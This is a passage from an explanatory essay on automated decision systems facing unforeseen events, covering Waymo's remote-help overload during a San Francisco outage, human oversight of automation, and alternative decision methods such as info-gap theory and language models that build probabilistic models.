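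Waymo's hotline for first responders became overloaded too. According to KTVU, a local television station, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor texted the company's chief executive about blocked streets. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that he sent his first message, about a car blocking a fire truck, at 5:46 p.m., nine minutes before the company suspended the service.

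Waymo's account supports the main prediction of the workload calculation, that one shared event can overwhelm staff who easily handle scattered requests. It is less clear whether the company simply had too few people. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), Waymo says that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 cars. These figures date from February 2026. If they also held in December, and each of the 829 cars had needed three minutes of help every half hour, Waymo would have needed 83 workers, more than it had on duty worldwide.

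But the letter also says that the average request gets an answer within seconds. If a request took 30 seconds of a worker's time, the same requests would need only 14 people. All 70 would have been busy only if each car asked for help about every six minutes. Perhaps the cars did so for a while, or each answer took much longer than usual because the streets were so congested. The letter mentions another possible bottleneck, which is that each request goes only to a worker certified for that type.

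Outsiders cannot calculate how many staff a company would need in an emergency, because the number of requests for remote help per hour and the time each one took are missing. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Markey's office, reports that all seven driverless-vehicle companies he questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote workers help their cars.

The cars had a rule for dark traffic signals and usually followed it correctly. The company had also used the confirmation requests successfully in smaller outages, but it had not prepared for so many cars to send them at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". As with the banks' capital rules in March 2020, a safeguard designed for individual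 failures caused trouble when it applied to everyone at the same time.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. This is a sensible fix because workers had been answering nearly the same question repeatedly, and one judgment about the region can now replace many of those answers.

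A surge also affects whether a procedure should ask for help or act alone. Chow's rule assigns a fixed loss to asking, but in a surge that loss grows with the queue. In the clinic, asking the specialist was worthwhile because it carried a loss of 0.08, while operating without her had an expected loss of 0.12. If a long wait raised the loss from asking to 0.3, the procedure should decide alone. But the figure of 0.12 relies on the clinic's model, and whatever caused the surge may also have made the model wrong. Waymo's cars can reasonably cross dark traffic signals with less help because they have a good rule for them, but acting with less help would be dangerous in an emergency for which they have no such rule.

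After the outage, Koopman said regulators should require proof that the companies can handle an earthquake (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). A storm in November 2026 was a smaller test. Several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo again paused its service in the city (Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026)). Campbell does not attribute these jams to slow remote help, but the report shows that preparing a fleet for one kind of shared event does not prepare it for the next.

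### When human intervention helps and when it hurts

Automated systems may still be better off with supervisors. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration's *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (2023) examines accidents in which the crew's intervention prevented the worst outcome. Airline disasters have also become rarer during the decades in which aircraft makers added automation and kept pilots in charge of it, although this record doesn't show how much the pilots contributed and how much the automation did.

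Accident statistics make the combination of pilot and automation look worse than it is. Insurance Journal (2018) cites a 2013 FAA report which found that in more than 60 percent of 26 accidents, pilots made errors after an abrupt change in the automation. The sample leaves out crews who coped with such a change and landed safely, so the figure does not measure how likely a pilot is to respond badly.

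People can also make an automated decision worse. In a case that the National Transportation Safety Board investigated, a Waymo car asked for help near a school bus that had its stop sign extended. The car illegally passed the bus after acting on incorrect information from the remote worker. The companies had all assured Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office raises the possibility that the worker was looking at outdated information or did not know American traffic rules, but does not establish either. This is a single case, but it shows that the car's own check on human advice can fail.

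Whether overrides help on balance depends on how often the procedure is wrong. Suppose the clinic's specialist corrects 80 percent of the procedure's mistakes but also overturns 5 percent of its correct decisions.

| | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without the specialist | 2% | 50% |
| Mistakes she leaves uncorrected | 0.4% | 10% |
| Correct decisions she overturns | 4.9% | 2.5% |
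| Wrong decisions with the specialist | 5.3% | 12.5% |

In familiar conditions, she more than doubles the number of wrong decisions, because there are few mistakes for her to correct and many correct decisions for her to wrongly overturn. She reduces errors only if the procedure is wrong in more than about 6 percent of cases. A hospital that compared her record with the program's in an ordinary year might conclude that she should stop interfering, and would then lose her help when conditions changed. The table may overstate that help, because it assumes she is as accurate in changed conditions as in familiar ones, and Bainbridge's argument gives reasons to doubt this.

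It may also be hard to tell who was right. Kaliardos and Hansman (1999), in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes*, point out that designers often need people where nobody can state an explicit measure of a good decision. If a doctor overrules the clinic because a patient would hate to lose his sense of taste, her decision will count as a mistake in a comparison based on cure rates.

### Designs that help the supervisor

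Designers have tried to divide work between people and machines by simple rules, such as giving each task to whichever does it better, or automating everything possible and leaving the rest to a person. Kaliardos and Hansman explain that such rules rarely succeed because the best arrangement for each task may not be the best for the whole system. A machine that controls a process more accurately can leave the person watching it with a poorer understanding of the process.

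Bainbridge would choose the response to a failure according to the time available. If stopping is simple and causes little disruption, the system should shut itself down. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, an operator can gain time with responses she has practiced until she can do them without thinking. A car on San Francisco's streets doesn't fit neatly into any of these cases, because it can stop in seconds, but stopping causes little disruption only if the car is out of the way.

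She also recommends that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impractical, practice on a simulator. The automatic system should fail obviously, because gradual degradation, though often admired, is harder for a supervisor to notice. If the supervisor has to check individual decisions, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the supervisor can follow, even if that is less efficient.

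Woods focuses on supervisors who manage several automated systems. He proposes displaying what each system is about to do, so that the supervisor can see a conflict coming. He also suggests monitoring spare capacity and bringing in help before it runs out. In the illustration with 500 units, a single supervisor who waited for the queue to grow would already be hours behind. Waymo's new alert works on this principle, but it also requires people who can step in. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the U.S. road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup staff for catastrophic failures.

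Woods also wants designers to test people and machines together while something disrupts their work. In a study he reports, AI assistance helped with some problems and did harm with others, depending on their difficulty, and explaining the AI's advice did not improve the joint result. Testing the program and its users separately would have missed these effects.

Simulators cannot prepare operators for every fault, because instructors cannot simulate faults that nobody knows about. Bainbridge suggests using faults that the instructor knows and the trainee does not, so that trainees practice reasoning from what they know about the process. Written procedures cannot replace this practice, because they do not cover every event and operators have to fill in the gaps. She finds it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence.

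## Whether other decision methods are less brittle

The clinic could try a different decision method instead of a better supervisor. Fox and Krause complained that classical theory takes supervision for granted, and they proposed a method that weighs arguments instead of probabilities.

### Arguments for and against

Fox and Krause call their alternative a symbolic decision procedure. An argument has three parts: a proposition, a sign, and the grounds, which are the facts and general knowledge behind it. For example, a patient's age and weight loss may be grounds for an argument that supports cancer. The sign shows whether the argument confirms, supports, opposes or eliminates the proposition. A program can simply count the arguments for and against each option, or it can sort the options into classes:

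- Conceivable: no argument eliminates the option.
- Possible: it is conceivable, and at least one argument supports it.
- Plausible: it is possible, and no argument opposes it.
- Confirmed: it is conceivable, and at least one argument confirms it.

The designer can give the program general advice, such as to propose any possible cause of a symptom as a diagnosis, instead of listing the options for each decision. The program then adds new options as information comes in. Because it stores the grounds for every conclusion, it can also withdraw an argument when one of the argument's assumptions turns out to be false.

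Suppose the clinic uses such a program for the patient with the usual findings. (The rules here are invented.) Ulcers are common, which counts toward that diagnosis, but ulcer patients very rarely have these findings, which counts against it. The findings support cancer, assuming the patient takes no drug that could cause them. Then a doctor adds the painkiller to the patient's record, and the program's drug reference lists stomach irritation as a side effect.

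| Diagnosis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | Possible | Possible |
| Cancer | Plausible | Conceivable |
| Side effect | Not proposed | Plausible |

The program withdraws the argument for cancer and proposes a side effect of the painkillers instead, although nobody had connected painkillers with this decision. It only needed the drug's side effects to be in the reference, where somebody had put them, perhaps for another purpose. The classical procedure would have needed a new row in its table, with a prior and a probability for the findings.

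However, the classes are coarse. When the designer added the side effect to the classical model, cancer still had a probability of 0.15, about twice that of ulcer, but the argument-based program ranks cancer below ulcer. "Conceivable" covers a chance of 15 percent as well as one in a million, and a doctor would probably want to investigate the first and ignore the second. Fox and Krause allow numbers in place of the four signs where good data exist, but somebody has to supply them.

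### The domino model

Fox and colleagues later developed the method into the "domino" model, named after the shape of its diagram. The nodes are states such as beliefs, goals and plans, and the arrows are the processes that lead from one to another. They describe ten functions that any general decision maker needs in some form. For the clinic's patient, these might work as follows:

| Function | Example |
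|---|---|
| Maintaining beliefs | Record the findings and the painkiller |
| Raising goals | Decide what is causing the findings |
| Generating options | Propose ulcer, cancer and the side effect |
| Constructing reasons | Find arguments for and against each |
| Aggregating reasons | Rank the three diagnoses |
| Commitment | Accept the side effect if more tests would not be worth their cost |
| Carrying out a plan | Schedule a change of medicine and a later visit |
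| Action | Tell the patient to stop taking the painkiller |
| Monitoring | Check whether the symptoms go away |
| Learning | Keep the case for future decisions |

Expected utility is one way to carry out the fifth function, and Bayes' rule is one way to carry out the first. The model therefore describes the work around classical theory more than it competes with it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the functions are too general to predict how people decide, or to be falsifiable as a theory of human decisions.

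In a simulation illustrating the model, one program chooses a drug for Mrs. Smith, an elderly patient who may have had a heart attack. It provisionally selects aspirin and consults a second program specializing in drug safety. The second program has a general rule that there is an argument against any treatment that worsens a condition the patient has. Mrs. Smith's records show gastritis, which aspirin worsens, so both programs end up preferring another drug. The rule works for any combination of drug and condition in the knowledge base, so nobody had to write a separate rule for aspirin and gastritis. However, the simulation is only an illustration, and all the facts it needed were already in the programs or the records.

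### What the two comparisons tested

Fox's 1980 study of about 400 patients compared the simple Bayesian program with a set of rules that contained no probabilities. A typical rule was that an elderly patient who has lost weight may have cancer. According to Fox and Krause, the rules roughly matched the Bayesian program's 70 percent accuracy and used only half of the available symptom data.

They also report a 1991 computer simulation in which Chard compared a purely symbolic program with a probabilistic one. The two behaved differently only when the diagnosis was uncommon, with a prior probability of at most 0.03. Chard concluded that the symbolic approach would have no disadvantage as long as it could detect the less common conditions.

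These results are good evidence that a diagnostic program can often do without exact numbers. They are not evidence about unforeseen events, because the 1980 study included only patients with listed conditions, and a simulation can produce only the diseases its author put into it. Chard's result is slightly discouraging, because the painkiller's side effect has a prior of 0.02, which is in the range where the symbolic program had trouble.

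Leaving out the numbers does not protect a program from changes in them either. When the share of cancer patients at the clinic fell from 10 to 4 percent, drugs became the better choice for patients with the usual findings. A rule that treats these findings as evidence of cancer would still have favored surgery. The designer of the classical procedure could at least have corrected the prior.

### Rule-based programs are brittle too

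Critics were already calling rule-based programs brittle in the 1980s. In 1985, Douglas Lenat and his colleagues proposed overcoming the brittleness of expert systems with a huge store of common-sense knowledge, and in 1986 John Holland proposed letting programs learn.

The objection applies to symbolic decision procedures because a knowledge base is also a list that somebody wrote. A program that follows the advice to propose possible causes of symptoms can propose only causes in its knowledge base. If the clinic's drug reference does not mention stomach irritation, the program will not propose it. It will keep the argument for cancer, because nothing in its knowledge base contradicts the assumption that no drug caused the findings.

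PROforma, the programming language that Fox and colleagues built on the domino model, has this limitation. It has many medical applications in routine use, including a telephone service that advised patients in Britain, but as of 2013 its least developed functions were the ones that matter most in unexpected circumstances. The theory calls for falling back on general knowledge when no specific solution is known, but PROforma programs could only retrieve options from a knowledge base. The language did not support learning and had no specific support for monitoring, although programmers could build monitoring from its general features.

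Fox and Krause anticipated part of the problem. They wanted a program to be able to check whether it was approaching a decision in the right way, and they considered this perhaps the hardest theoretical challenge in their field. Explicit assumptions help because a program can check only those that somebody has written down. But the clinic's designer would have had to think of painkillers before writing down an assumption about them.

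### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, keeps the mathematical model but gives up on finding the best option. The decision maker specifies a result that would be good enough and chooses the option that can tolerate the largest error in the model while still achieving it. The robustness of an option q is

robustness(q, r) = max { h : min over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ≥ r }

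where r is the required result, u is the uncertain quantity, U(h) contains every value of u within a distance h of the estimate, and R(q, u) is the result of option q if u is the true value. One starts at the estimate and increases h until the worst value of u within that distance makes the result unacceptable.

In the example of the pump that might break down in gritty water, the designer estimates that the daily chance of a breakdown is zero. On that estimate, running the pump at full speed is worth 100, while running it at reduced speed, where grit does no harm, is worth 80.

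| Required value | Highest breakdown chance that full speed tolerates | Reduced speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.5% | Always good enough |
| 60 | 0.67% | Always good enough |
| 90 | 0.11% | Never good enough |

If 60 is good enough, the pump should run slowly. If the designer needs 90, only full speed can provide it, but a very small error in the estimate would make it fail. To choose a speed, she does not need to know how probable grit is, but she must decide how much is enough.

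"Robust satisficing" is a version of Simon's satisficing that takes errors in the model into account. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) reprints an abstract by Barry Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Cliff Dacso, who propose it as the standard of rational choice when nobody can meaningfully specify the probabilities. They warn that aiming for the highest utility in such conditions may be self-deceptive.

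### Searching near a guess

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has campaigned against info-gap theory for years. In *Responsible decision-making in the face of severe uncertainty*, he objects that the theory's results can only be as good as the estimate they start from. If uncertainty is severe, the estimate may be a wild guess, and he sees no reason to trust an analysis of its "immediate neighborhood".

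As an artificial example, suppose the clinic guesses that 20 percent of its patients take the painkiller. Plan A gives acceptable results if the true share is between 10 and 30 percent. Plan B does so unless the true share is between 24 and 26 percent. Plan A tolerates an error of 10 percentage points and plan B an error of only 4, so plan A ranks higher under info-gap theory. That ranking is sensible if the guess is probably close. If the true share could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, plan B looks much better, because it fails in only 2 percent of that range, compared with 80 percent for plan A.

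Sniedovich also argues that the robustness formula is maximin, an old worst-case method, under another name. In the pump example, if the designer gives a robust Markov decision process a set of breakdown chances from 0 to 0.67 percent, the worst-case value of full speed is 60. If she instead starts with a required value of 60, info-gap theory gives 0.67 percent as the highest breakdown chance she can tolerate. Although the theory is therefore less original than its supporters suggest, it can still be useful when a designer knows what result she needs but not how large an error to expect.

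Ben-Haim (2012) compares info-gap robustness with worst-case robustness and argues that robust decisions made without probabilities are sometimes good probabilistic bets. For example, if small errors are much more likely than large ones, an option that tolerates larger errors is often more likely to succeed. This argument answers Sniedovich's objection only when the estimate is better than a wild guess. For the clinic, it supports plan A if the share is probably near 20 percent, but somebody has to judge whether it is.

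A missing possibility is a more serious problem, because U(h) contains only values of quantities already in the model. Increasing h in the clinic's original model would cover errors in the proportion of ulcer and cancer patients, but it would never add the side effect.

Smithson and Ben-Haim (2015), in *Reasoned Decision Making Without Math?*, accept that many real problems are too uncertain and complicated for a realistic mathematical model. They instead use the theory for qualitative advice, and recommend choices that people can adapt later as a substitute for calculated robustness. Their example is SARS, a respiratory disease that was new to medicine when it spread internationally in 2003, so no doctor could have had it on a list of diagnoses. A hospital can isolate patients before anyone knows the cause and relax the rules later, but it cannot undo sending infectious patients home. This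 advice does not depend on a list of causes, so it could help with an unforeseen event, but the hospital's staff must still decide which choices are adaptable and when to change course.

### Building a model for each case

Another approach keeps expected utility but changes the point at which the model is built. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) describes an airline that sees smoke coming from an engine and must choose between replacing and repairing it. Replacing the engine is expensive but will probably keep the aircraft on schedule. A repair is cheaper but may fail and cause a delay.

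An analyst who models this decision for one flight can treat the departure time, the available spare parts and the age of the aircraft as fixed, but a program that advises on every flight must let them vary. Designers usually add adjustable numbers to the model. This works only if the cases differ in those numbers and not in their causes or options, because a conventional decision model cannot express a general relationship without listing every instance in advance.

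Wellman and colleagues therefore store general knowledge separately and have the program build a small decision model for each case. Breese's program ALTERID starts with the user's question and follows causal links backward until it reaches facts it already has or causes with a known prior. At each step it also looks for other facts that might be relevant. In the clinic, a program like this could include the side effect only for patients who take the painkiller.

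Joining separate pieces of knowledge requires some assumption about how they interact. If a finding has ten possible causes, there are 1,024 combinations of causes, and a full table needs a probability for each. Goldman's language FRAIL3 offers a shortcut called the noisy-OR, which assumes that causes act independently. If one cause produces the finding with probability p and another with probability q, then the two together produce it with probability

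p + (1 − p) × q

For a patient with both an ulcer and the side effect, this gives 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The clinic can then add a newly discovered cause with one number instead of revising the whole table. The shortcut gives the wrong answer if the causes interact, for example if the painkiller makes ulcers bleed.

Wellman and colleagues consider keeping out irrelevant factors perhaps the hardest part of building models automatically. In medicine, almost any event can affect any other through some chain of causes, so the program has to leave some out. The finished model is "effectively a closed world", so the calculation ignores whatever was left out. Building a model on demand replaces one closed list of factors for all patients with a new one for each patient, which helps only if the knowledge base contains the missing cause.

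New information can also invalidate a model after the program has built it. Most of these early programs had no way to tell whether an earlier recommendation still held. Wellman and colleagues suggest attaching to each model the assumptions it depends on, much as Fox and Krause attach grounds to each argument. In 1992 none of the programs was ready for routine use, and nobody had really tested whether experts could write knowledge bases broad enough for them.

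### Language models that write the model

Language models contain a great deal of general knowledge that nobody had to enter by hand. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, used one to build a new probabilistic model for each problem, in five steps:

1. The language model translates the observations and questions into code.
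2. It writes eight descriptions of the background, stating which variables matter and how they affect one another. Each comes with a list of the dependencies between variables.
3. It scores the descriptions, and the system keeps the best one.
4. It turns that description into a probabilistic program, which is code that simulates how causes and chance produce the observations.
5. The computer runs the program many times, keeps the runs that match what happened, and calculates the answers from those runs.

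The last step applies Bayes' rule. The language model supplies the list of possibilities and the probabilities, which in a classical procedure come from the designer.

The problems were short stories about tug-of-war, canoe races and a biathlon. Participants used a few results to judge how strong each athlete was, how much effort they had made or how well they had shot, and who would win the next contest. The 78 participants in the first experiment read an explanation of how the variables were related, while the 80 in the second were given only the variables' names. In the third, Wong and colleagues asked 20 people to invent a new detail that would change a prediction, and 20 others judged stories that included such details.

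In one example, Kay wins a tug-of-war match but pulls a shoulder muscle, an injury that limits her from then on. A hand-written model of strength and effort has no variable for injuries. The language model added one, with a 5 percent chance of such an injury in each match and a 30 percent loss of strength afterward.

Wong and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's answers and with those of the same language model without a probabilistic program. The system's answers were generally closer to people's than the language model's were, and about as close as people's answers were to one another. The system's advantage was largest in the third experiment, while the two methods did about equally well in the biathlon. The language model alone sometimes gave too much weight to surprising evidence. For example, it might rate an athlete who usually lost as strong after a single win, whereas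 people and the probabilistic programs gave more weight to her other results.

This is the most direct test here of a method that adds variables nobody had put in the model beforehand, and it worked fairly well. But Wong and colleagues measured the system's agreement with people, who may share its mistakes, rather than its accuracy, and the system made no decisions. The 5 and 30 percent in Kay's case are also not based on data, so they are as hard to justify as the clinic's numbers for "something else".

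The new details were also rather easy to handle. Each story stated its detail explicitly, so the system did not have to notice that something was missing. Wong and colleagues selected nine of 81 comments, keeping those that described one event or fact about one athlete and excluding those about general conditions such as rain. Even so, the system could recombine familiar ideas in new ways but had trouble inventing a new one. It often failed to represent that an injury affects later matches but not earlier ones until the researchers gave it an example and ready-made code for the order of events.

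Wong and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a 2024 language model that newer ones have far surpassed. They expected stronger models to answer such questions better by themselves and also to write better probabilistic programs, so the advantage may have grown or shrunk.

Given a patient's full record, such a system would very likely connect the painkiller with the findings, because many painkillers are well known to irritate the stomach. A doctor could then read the program it wrote and correct a doubtful number. But if nobody had asked the patient about his medicines, the system would have to generate that question itself. It could also offer, at best, a guess about a side effect that nobody had yet described.

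Two papers from 2026 apply language models to other parts of the decision. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* uses them to fill in the probabilities of a network with a specified structure. Its health services example has 8 variables and 99 separate numbers. This saves a great deal of work but does not add a variable that the structure leaves out. *YUKTI* starts earlier, turning a description of the situation in ordinary words into an optimization problem with variables, goals and limits.

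*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), from Microsoft, describes training language models to maximize expected utility. The researchers first asked a model for its probabilities, then changed only the utilities and the wording of the problem, which should have left its beliefs unchanged. In some problems they replaced a utility that the decision required with irrelevant text. The trained models learned to recognize when they could not justify a decision, and much of what they learned carried over to new subjects and wordings. A clinic program with this ability might stop when it reached the drug that dulls the sense of taste, instead of giving it a perfect score. But in these problems the outcome was listed and only its utility was missing. A missing outcome is harder to notice, because the problem looks complete without it.

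### The Bayesian defense

Wellman and colleagues agree with Fox that a decision program needs help identifying options and relevant factors, but they do not think this is a reason to abandon Bayesian decision theory. In their view, the mistake is to start with one model and expect it to cover every situation.

The clinic's failures fit this diagnosis, since the same formula ranks the better choice higher once the model includes the side effect or the scanner. The rival methods share this weakness. An argument-based program also fails when its knowledge base lacks the side effect, and info-gap theory fails when the model has no variable for it.

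The drawback of this defense is that if every failure is due to the model, the rule offers no protection against a bad one. Even Lindley accepted a limit of this kind. According to Fox and colleagues, he wrote that expected utility theory offers no scientific guidance on how to frame a decision or how to tell that one is needed.

Some Bayesians have tried to apply the theory to model building too, by treating each possible extension of a model as an option with drawbacks and benefits. Wellman and colleagues describe no program that did this explicitly, and they note that it requires knowing how a larger model would affect the quality of the decision. Simon's objection that the returns to a search are hard to estimate in advance also applies here.
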